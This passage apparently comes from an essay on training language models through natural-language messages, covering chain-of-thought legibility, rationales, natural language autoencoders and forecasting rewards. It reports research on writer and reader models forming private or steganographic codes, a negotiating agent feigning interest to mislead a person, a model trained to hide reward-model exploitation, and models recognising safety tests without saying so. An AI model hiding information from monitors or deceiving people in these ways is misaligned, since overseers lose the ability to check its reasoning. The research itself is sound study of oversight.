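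Much stranger text has appeared in larger models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Such passages seem atypical of frontier models, at least as of 2025. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored high on both. Because the rater was a language model, it may have found some text easier to follow than a person would.

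Ratings also depend on how legibility is defined. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) scores reasoning on length, repetition and changes of direction, and separately tests whether a weaker model can continue a partial solution, so grammatical reasoning can still do badly on all of these measures.

Some reports of gibberish may come from faulty software. In 2025, Jose reported that several reasoning models, including R1, sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, and that removing the illegible parts made their answers worse. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, repeated the R1 experiment through a different hosting company. With the first host, 20.3% of attempts had scored 7 or more for illegibility. With the new host, no attempt scored above 5, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the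 questions where the first host's reasoning had been least legible, the error rate fell from 78% to 48%.

Jose accepted that a bad setup had probably contaminated the R1 results. He also pointed out that illegible text could be better for a model than no text but worse than clear reasoning, which would reconcile his removal test with the new results. When he sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions, he found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. This gives little support to the idea that illegible text gives a model an advantage.

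### What keeps the text readable, and what it costs

Supervised training on readable examples makes readable wording common before training with the reward begins. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Readable examples might also be hard to collect. In the forum discussion *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, one participant suggests filtering an older model's reasoning for legibility before training a new model on it, but also says that almost all of the reasoning from o3, an OpenAI model, contains some odd wording.

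The effect of a supervised start can fade, so some researchers return to imitation during training, as Lewis and colleagues did after every four updates. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this without further human text. The researchers repeatedly copied the model, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate the copy's output. In two communication games, this reduced drift and improved performance on the task, but it required extra rounds of training.

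A KL penalty applies to every token and needs no examples, but it also penalizes useful changes, such as a better method that the reference model would rarely write. Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They conclude that keeping reasoning readable may require giving up some performance at the frontier.

Their theorem doesn't establish that, because their measure of drift covers more than readability. It also covers the answer, so a model that never gave a wrong answer would have infinite drift, because people sometimes give wrong answers. A model that always wrote the same flawless English solution would also have infinite drift, because it would never write the other solutions that people might. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers. But people can often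 read a proof that they couldn't have found. Experiments are needed to measure the size of the trade-off, and Sullivan and Koller haven't yet run any on this point.

A frozen reader prevents the two models from inventing a language together, but the writer may learn habits that work only on that reader. Lewis and colleagues' agents often just rephrased the same demand, which worked on the frozen partner. People were more likely to walk away, and the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3% after reinforcement learning. Training with several different readers should discourage such habits. But it takes more computation, and the prompts that transferred between models suggest it wouldn't rule out gibberish.

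A readability reward acts on the wording directly, but the model learns whatever the reward measures. A reward for language consistency would give English words in random order the highest score. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) tested a broader reward in a translation game, favoring text to which a language model assigned high probability. This reduced drift somewhat, but the words still lost their meanings, and the text overused common grammatical words. The paper therefore added a second constraint that tied the text to images.

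### Readable text that misleads

The sentence about the cost of the dog is easy to read but false. Yu and colleagues found an equally readable solution that calculated the area of a triangle when the question was about a square. Readers can see that they shouldn't rely on gibberish, but a fluent false statement looks the same to them as a true one.

Lewis and colleagues' negotiators show that such statements can also earn points. In one dialogue with a person, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The agent began by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it gave up the books as well, as if making a concession, and kept the hats for the maximum score of 10. The frozen partner and the regular updates on human dialogues kept its messages in clear English but didn't stop it from learning to feign interest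 in the books.

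## Can text help the reader and still be false?

The negotiating agent's feigned interest in the books depended on its partner taking the words at face value. A reader trained together with the writer can learn to interpret words differently, so a false sentence can give it correct information.

### Twenty-four codes for four colours

Suppose a writer model sees a ball that is red, blue, green or yellow with equal probability, and writes one of those four words. A reader model receives only the word and guesses the ball's colour. Both models receive a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

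Any code that gives each colour its own word lets a matching reader be right every time. All 24 such codes (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) earn the full reward, but only one is truthful for all four colours. Six are truthful for two colours, eight for one and nine for none.

The argument extends to any set of messages. Let W be the writer, R the reader, and σ any rule that swaps the messages around. Then

$$J(\sigma\circ W,\;R\circ\sigma^{-1})=J(W,R)$$

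If the writer swaps one message for another and the reader reverses the swap, every prediction stays the same. A reward computed only from predictions therefore can't favour the truthful code, no matter how much data the models train on.

Which code the models settle on depends on whether the reader is trained and how both models use words at the start. If the reader is frozen and gives each word its usual meaning, a code that is truthful for two colours earns 0.5, and only the fully truthful code earns 1. If both models are trainable but start out using ordinary English, the truthful code is still fairly stable, because accuracy falls to 50% if the writer swaps "red" and "blue" and the reader doesn't change with it.

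Training doesn't keep a word accurate if the reader ignores it. Suppose the writer must also name the ball's material, which the reader doesn't use. "Red rubber ball" and "red glass ball" then earn the same reward, so training doesn't correct a writer that makes up the material. Now suppose the reader must also predict the ball's size, but the writer has no word for size. The writer and reader could come to use "rubber" for large balls and "glass" for small ones. The stated material would often be false, but it would always help the reader predict the size.

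### Passing on the answer

A text made entirely of true quotations can also earn the reward through answer leakage, without giving any reasons. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes an early system that shows how. Its first network selects a short rationale from a review, which must be sufficient for a second network to predict the rating.

The selecting network reads the whole review, so it can work out the rating itself. It could then select "the" from every favourable review and "a" from every unfavourable one. The second network would learn this signal and predict the rating perfectly. The selected words appear in the review, but they don't explain its rating.

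*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls such selections degenerate and adds a third network to prevent them. This network tries to predict the rating from the words left out of the rationale, and the selecting network gets more reward when that prediction is wrong. If the selection is only "the", the remaining words still reveal the rating, so the selecting network loses reward. To avoid this, it has to put the revealing phrases in the rationale. The paper reports better predictions and better rationales.

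The remedy works only when the rationale is an excerpt from the input. The lender's note is written freely, so there is nothing to remove from the annual report, and a third network could always predict from the full report.

### Rewarding a reporter for being useful

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, considers a similar scheme for getting a model to report what it has learned about the world. It describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show. The model may have internal information that someone has tampered with a camera, even though the picture looks normal. The problem is to train a reporter that reveals such facts. If people score the reporter's answers, it may learn to say what a person watching the cameras would believe.

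One category of entries in the prize contest that followed proposed training the reporter to be useful to another AI. In *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human*, the reporter answers questions about the situation, and a predictor uses those answers to forecast what happens next. A reporter that repeats what people would believe leaves out the tampering, which makes the forecasts worse, so honest answers should receive more reward.

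The counterexample is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text. It works like the colour code, but with a much larger vocabulary. The reporter can vary its wording without changing the meaning, and the predictor can learn what each variation stands for. The reporter can also encode information in its answers to questions people can't check. Twenty such yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million situations, even if every answer is false. Penalising needless variation would discourage the simplest versions, but according to the discussion of the entry, it doesn't solve the general problem.

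### Describing an activation in words

The best-studied test of whether such codes appear is the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in English and then rebuilds it from the description.

In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a program records the activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. The writer is a copy of that model. It receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reader is another copy, cut off after the same layer, that turns the description into an estimate R(z). With every activation scaled to length 1, the loss is

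$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_h\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim W(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the reader's loss is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

The two models learn from the same batch of descriptions. The reader takes an ordinary regression step towards the true activations. The writer takes a policy gradient step with the negative squared error as its reward, while treating the reader as fixed.

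Training was unstable when both models started as plain copies. The writer had never been given an activation in place of a word, and it produced nonsense. In some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list the features a language model would use to predict the next words. They then trained the writer to produce these summaries from the matching activations and the reader to turn the summaries into activations.

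This starting point explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60% to 80%. The text also became more informative during training, improving for all three Claude models on five tests of facts that the activation probably contained. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Opus 4.6.

Editing a description can also change what the original model does. Partway through a rhyming couplet, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reader, and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation. The model then completed the rhyme with the new theme about half the time. So the descriptions contain information connected to the model's behaviour, but individual statements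 in them may still be false.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of the claims about the text the model had been reading were false, and that this share stayed roughly flat during training. They then deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

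Claims that don't help the reader could survive for the same reason as the ball's invented material. But a false claim can help the reader if it names the right general subject. For example, naming a different king from the same dynasty still moves the rebuilt activation in roughly the right direction.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how many claims the reader was using. He altered one claim in a description and compared the reconstruction scores before and after:

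$$\Delta r(c)=r(z)-r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with only claim c changed. The score r is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for the similarity expected between unrelated activations. If changing the claim lowers r by more than a threshold, the claim is grounded, meaning that the reader's output depends on it. Both grounded and ungrounded claims can be true or false.

Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims made by a publicly released writer for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

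These figures are lower bounds because the test misses some claims that the reader uses. In a control test, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%, still a small minority. The test can also overstate grounding when an edit changes more than the target claim. One editing model often did this, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold, so Dingeto used a different model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

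The score comes mostly from the general subject. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Many specific facts also seem to be missing from the activation. Simple classifiers trained on the activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. The writer therefore often adds details that it could not have read from the activation.

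Two further attempts to make the writer rely on specific claims failed. Dingeto rewarded descriptions for having more grounded clauses, once by filtering samples and once with GRPO. Training scores improved, but results on the separate claim-by-claim test did not. The writer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

### Codes that only one reader understands

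Dingeto built a small artificial world, in which he knew the contents of every story, to find out whether writers also use false words as signals. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He took the activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending, so a correct statement about either of the last two could only be a guess.

The table shows one description, which scored 0.94. The correct story was about Mia in a forest with a compass.

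| Claim in the description | True? | Drop in score when altered | Grounded at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| She carries a mirror | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 | Yes |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 | No |

The reader relied on three false claims and hardly used the true one. The word "paint" had the largest effect, although the activation couldn't contain the activity. The writer apparently used it to pass on something else, as in the example where "rubber" means large.

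A related false claim can help even an ordinary reader, so false but grounded wording alone doesn't prove a private code. Dingeto therefore replaced the reader with one that had trained without seeing this writer's output. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reader wasn't simply worse. Private codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

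The swap works for the same reason that most of the colour codes fail when the reader takes the words literally. It is also more precise than the transfer test in Markovian training, because it checks each claim separately. In the transfer test, a new reader might do well overall by using the true parts of a text, even if other parts contain a code.

The evidence from larger models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Each change caused only a small drop in reconstruction, which didn't grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions caused larger drops, but those changes also removed information. The researchers found little sign of hidden messages, though they think enough training would probably produce them.

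*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reached a similar result with a released Qwen system. A model from outside the pair rewrote descriptions while keeping their meaning. The median rewrite moved the rebuilt activation 2.1% as far as swapping in a description from another conversation did. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. About 5% of the rewrites moved it much further than the median, and reading them didn't reveal why, so some hidden conventions may remain.

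The same experiments help explain why the paper's score barely differed between true descriptions and slightly falsified ones. The reader was far more sensitive to rewording than to a changed fact. Changing one claim in a description, such as "trademark" to "copyright", increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees.

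These measurements counted the writer's original description as true, which is doubtful because the writer invents so much. They are good evidence that changing a claim barely affects the reader, but weaker evidence about how a claim's truth affects it.

### Does better reconstruction bring more truth?

The supervised start also affects whether the finished descriptions are true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers trained one Qwen system on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the system trained on ordinary summaries explained 70% of the variance, and the one trained on false summaries explained 68%. A judge model rated 7.6% of the first system's claims as plausible,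 meaning true of the text, and 0.7% of the second's.

The ordinary system had started at 21%, so its claims became less truthful as its reconstructions improved, possibly because most of the score came from a few accurate phrases. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained a system using only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes that last word, it explained 67% of the variance.

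Reinforcement learning did remove false text that took up space without helping. In a separate run, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every training summary, and it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 updates. A sentence that is the same in every description can't help the reader rebuild a particular activation, and it uses up part of the 150-token limit. An invented detail that varies with the subject can help the reader, so the length limit doesn't remove it.

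Lek and colleagues retrained natural language autoencoders on three open models and found the same general pattern. As reconstruction improved, the share of false or unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points and the writing got worse, but the descriptions became more useful. A separate model got better at using them to distinguish between closely related texts, such as one where Alice lent Bob a book and one where Bob lent Alice a book.

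The increase conflicts with the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported. Different models and methods of judging claims may explain the difference. Lek and colleagues counted any claim that the source text didn't support. A correct description of the model's plan to write "rabbit" could fail that test, because the word hadn't appeared yet. Their rates, more than 75% for every released system, therefore don't measure how many claims described the activations falsely.

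### A reward for ruling things out

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to asking the reader for a single best guess. When all activations have length 1, the lowest possible average error after description z is

$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit the description. Information that doesn't change the average earns nothing, even if it rules out many possibilities.

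Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left still average to zero. The best single guess has an error of 2 with or without the description, so the writer gets no reward for a true and useful one.

The Flow-NLA method gives the reader a noisy copy of the activation and the description, and the reader has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, the description "horizontal" lets the reader choose right. The writer's reward is based on how well the reader removes the noise, averaged over many noise levels. In the four-direction example, the correct description earns about ln 2, or 0.69, more than an uninformative one.

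The table compares this method with the researchers' own runs of the standard one. Unsupported claims include those that contradict the source text. Classification accuracy measures how well a separate model answered questions about the source text from the description alone.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
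|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma, 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus, 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions remained about as useful on this test and contained fewer unsupported claims, though most claims were still unsupported. Predictions of whether the model would answer or refuse a request got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and better for Gemma. The new reward still doesn't measure truth, so a false phrase that helps remove the noise can be rewarded as much as a true one. It isn't clear that the blind spot caused the extra invented claims, since differences in how the researchers ran the systems may have contributed.

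### What auditors can use

Despite these errors, the descriptions have helped auditors find real problems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated training questions into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples that fitted this explanation.

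They also tested an AI auditor on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models while hiding that it did so. With the descriptions, the auditor could identify the hidden motive without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits activations into many separate features, didn't reliably help. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of individual bad habits the auditor found. They also didn't help when the auditor could search just the documents that had taught the model about the biases, because searching alone worked well.

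Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. Both rules have some support. In their tests on Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme were accurate, compared with 24% of claims about details. Recurring claims were also more often true. But nearby activations contain much of the same information, so the same mistake could recur, and several descriptions that agree don't count as independent evidence.

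*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the themes reflect what is in the activation. The researchers combined activations in the style of "king minus man plus woman" and gave the result to released writers. Depending on the model, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, such as "queen". The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. They also revealed the secret word in most of the models that other researchers had trained to conceal one. A writer that only invented plausible text would be unlikely to do either.

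Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without correctly stating what it does. Their example is a description of an activation as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with the added claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning these words may be enough for the reader to rebuild the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

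This matters most when auditors want to know whether a model has recognised a safety test. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit, descriptions suggested such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned in its own text that it was being tested. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, or two sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

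These results are good evidence that the descriptions reflect something about tests. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activation might only represent that a prompt looks artificial, which would produce the same pattern even if the model had no belief about being tested. They also object to the advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. A researcher can check the Russian hypothesis against training data, but there may be no independent record of a model's hidden aim.

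I think their objection is right about claims of belief or intention, but the descriptions can still be useful. An auditor may lose some time on a false lead, but a correct one can point to a problem that nobody had thought to look for. The danger is that someone will treat a description as evidence of a motive, or conclude that there is no motive because the description doesn't mention one.

A text can omit information because the writer was given activations from the wrong layer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a writer on models with secret words. For six of the words, the writer revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. Giving a new writer activations from 28 layers at once made it more sensitive to such information, and it did about as well or better on the other tests.

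### Training the model to be checkable

Dingeto's own remedy, called RECAP, changes the model that produces the activations. During that model's training, small linear classifiers read its activations and try to predict facts that the developer has chosen in advance. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

The first term measures how well the model predicts text, the second measures how well the classifiers recover the chosen facts, and w is the weight on the second. The model therefore learns to keep those facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. After training, new classifiers are used to check whether the facts are still readable.

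In the artificial stories, this removed the private codes in all five runs and raised the model's average prediction loss by only 0.001. For the story about Mia, a new writer correctly named her, the forest and the compass, and changing any of these claims lowered the score by 0.32 or 0.33. The writer still made up an ending, but the reader ignored it.

The result was less complete on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to keep a readable record of whether each had recently appeared. About 44% to 46% of the words a new writer then stated were correct, compared with about 6% without RECAP. Many of the false words were still grounded.

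The new classifiers were more reliable than the descriptions. Given one true and one false claim, a classifier ranked the true claim higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto also simulated an attacker who replaced true words with the false ones that best preserved the reconstruction score. The attacker avoided about 87% of the penalty for a random false word. The classifier still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time, but without RECAP it did no better than chance.

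An auditor could therefore use the description to find a claim worth checking and the classifier to test it. But this works only for facts that the developer chose before training. RECAP gave no advantage for other words, so it wouldn't help an auditor check a motive that nobody had anticipated. Covering more facts also increases the prediction loss, which rose by 0.14 to 0.20 with 512 words, compared with about 0.01 with 64.

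The facts also have to remain part of training. When Dingeto trained the model further without the classifiers, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Using the classifiers at every tenth step preserved most of it.

Even a correct reading shows only that the activation contains a fact, and the model can still base its answer on something else. When Dingeto altered the activations at the point where the classifiers read them, the model's behaviour barely changed.

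## What happens when the prediction is about the real world?

A program can immediately compare a rebuilt activation with the original, or a mathematics answer with the known number. The lender has to wait a year to learn whether a company defaults, and the outcome depends partly on luck. If a note correctly describes a company as healthy just before a warehouse fire ruins it, training discourages that note. Training can also reward a note that invents a lawsuit if the company fails for another reason.

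In mathematics, a correct derivation always reaches the correct answer, though a model can guess the right answer there too. In forecasting, the less likely outcome often happens even when the reasoning was as good as possible. Sampling more notes about the same company doesn't average out this luck, because the lender would score even 1,000 of them against the same default or survival. That takes notes about many different companies, and even more companies if a single recession can cause dozens to default in the same year.

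### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often use the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening, and two forecasters say 0.70 and 0.95.

| Forecast | Loss if it happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss |
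|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

The bolder forecast scores better 70% of the time, but it loses so much the rest of the time that it is worse on average. For any true chance p, the expected loss is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term comes from luck, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is zero only when q equals p, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true chance. A score with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. The log score in the lender's example is also strictly proper.

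Some natural-looking rewards don't have this property. If the reward is 1 for naming the right outcome and 0 otherwise, the best policy is to put all the probability on the likelier outcome. *SanSi* (2026) notes that such a reward trains the answer and not the probability. Absolute error has the same flaw. For the 70% event, a forecast of q has an expected absolute error of 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1.

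A proper score identifies the better forecaster only over many events. With ten independent events like this one, the forecaster who says 0.70 has about an 85% chance of being ahead of the one who says 0.95. With 50 events, the chance is about 98%. Telling 0.70 from 0.75 with 95% reliability takes roughly 900 events.

### When dividing by the spread reverses the incentive

GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation. With uncertain outcomes, that division can undo the proper score.

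Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group has two samples, one forecasting 0.70 and the other 0.95. If the event happens, the 0.95 forecast's reward is 0.044 above the group average. If it doesn't, the reward is 0.206 below. The 0.95 forecast's mean advantage is therefore 0.7 × 0.044 − 0.3 × 0.206, or about −0.03, so training correctly discourages it. But dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards turns these advantages into +1 and −1, which makes the mean 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training encourages the 0.95 forecast even though it is less accurate.

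Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the general effect for large groups. Training behaves as if the chance of each outcome k were proportional to

$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

where $q_k$ is the true chance, $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rewards when outcome k happens, and ε is a tiny constant. In a large group split evenly between forecasts of 0.70 and 0.95, the apparent chance of the 70% event is about 92%. The target moves as the forecasts change, because the spreads change too.

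*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested this on artificial questions whose true probabilities were known. Standard GRPO pushed the forecasts to the lowest or highest value available, 0.01 or 0.99. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, was 0.239 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without the division. The same pattern appeared when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned about gene experiments, with calibration errors of 0.292 and 0.036. Accuracy on a plain yes-or-no answer was almost identical in every case, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

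The distortion can produce overconfidence, but Ye and colleagues show that with several possible outcomes it can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another.

### Three systems trained on events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model read headlines from before a chosen date, reasoned, and gave a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score. A larger run added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw each question only once, because it memorised the outcomes when questions were repeated.

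In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. A separate model, which wasn't involved in the training, determined the outcomes from later articles. The researchers tested the trained model on 500 more generated questions and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.

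| Test questions | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | Brier scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market prices: 0.151 |
| Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Generated from news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 |

The trained Polymarket result combines seven forecasts, which accounts for some of the gain. The best single model trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199. The Qwen model had more room to improve because, before training, it did barely better than always predicting 50%.

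Market prices were far more accurate than any of the models on the Polymarket questions, but the forecasts still contained some information that the prices lacked. Simulated one-share bets on every question, based on the combined forecasts, earned $52 on a total stake of $433. Nearly all of the $52 came from questions where the market price implied a chance between 40% and 60%.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for old questions by collecting 500 new ones each day that should resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would fall in a certain range. An agent searched the web and gave a probability. A day later, the program looked up the outcome and updated the agent using the negative Brier score. It discarded the questions that had no answer available by then, about 36% of the total. The researchers trained three models with 3 to 8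 billion parameters for eight days. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved, though the paper shows these results in graphs without exact figures. On a separate five-day test, some of the trained agents beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

Only the 2025 Polymarket study reports how often its forecasts were extreme. With standard GRPO, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One response described it as very unlikely that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, but gave a probability of 0.000. The share of extreme forecasts was 7.9% without the division by the spread, and 13.1% in the larger run, which also penalised gibberish and missing explanations. A high share doesn't prove overconfidence, since some events are almost certain, but a forecast of exactly zero for something merely unlikely is a clear mistake.

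Calibration improved in both other studies, which is evidence against a general drift to extremes. However, *Future-as-Label* left out the division and limited forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. *FutureWorld* trained for eight days, which may have been too short for a slow drift to appear.

None of the three studies tested whether the reasoning was sound or whether the forecasts depended on it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues checked the text for faults such as gibberish and sudden switches into Chinese, but they measured success only by the forecasts. Han and colleagues credit their gains to better searching and reasoning, which is plausible, but better guessing could produce the same forecast scores.

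Ye and colleagues came closer to examining the steps before the forecast. Their agent searched an archive of dated news and forecast the same event on several dates. This gave 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events, and so at most 1,028 independent outcomes. They divided the agent's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it had. Swapping evidence and forecasters between the trained and untrained versions showed that training had narrowed both gaps. The searches had therefore become more useful, but this doesn't show that the agent's written arguments were correct.

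Training on a proper score can also make a model avoid guessing. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model to answer open questions about events and state its confidence. With only a Brier reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. According to the paper, a correct guess made with low confidence received very little reward, so the model stopped making such guesses. Adding a reward for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4% and improved accuracy.

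### What a good forecast can rest on

A model can improve its score without learning to analyse events. Suppose 3% of the lender's companies default each year. A reader that always predicts 3% has an expected Brier score of 0.029 without using anything in the annual reports, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Using a base rate is good practice, but it becomes a problem if the note credits the low forecast to the company's excellent management. It is conjecture that the trained forecasters do this, but none of the three studies rules it out by comparing its model with a forecaster that always gives the base rate.

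An agent that searches the web can also copy someone else's forecast. The agents in *FutureWorld* could visit Polymarket, Metaculus and similar sites, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a substantial advantage. They didn't measure how much the agents relied on it. But the incentive to copy is strong, because in the earlier Polymarket test a model that repeated the market price would have scored 0.151, much better than the trained model's 0.190. The analysis written by a model that copied the price could have no bearing on its prediction.

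Leaked information is better documented, at least in tests of forecasting models. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies that overestimated models because the search results included articles from after the event, or because the models had already learned the outcome in training. If such articles get into the training questions, the reward favours finding the leak over weighing the evidence. For the Polymarket test set, Lee, Yang and colleagues used another model to flag headlines that revealed later events, and removed those questions. They describe no such check for the training questions, where they relied on dates from a news search service. A live system like *FutureWorld* largely avoids the problem, because the agent makes its forecast before the outcome exists.

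A model might also learn to tell a confident story that fits whichever outcome it has picked. Lee and colleagues argue that forecasting makes this easy, because a model can earn a higher reward by moving towards 0% or 100% without any justification. That is true for a single event once its outcome is known. Over many new events, a proper score penalises unjustified confidence, so the danger is greatest when a model sees the same questions repeatedly and memorises the outcomes. Their argument isn't experimental evidence, and there is little direct evidence from forecasting. In one output from the Polymarket study, the model wrote that it might be missing something and then gave a probability of 1. The text and the forecast don't match, but this doesn't show that training rewarded the model for persuasive stories.

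### Explaining people's choices

Psychologists are especially interested in text that leads to good predictions, because they want to know why people act as they do. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 13,102 choices between gambles. One problem offered $27 for certain, or a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The model reasoned about the options, then predicted what percentage of people would pick each.

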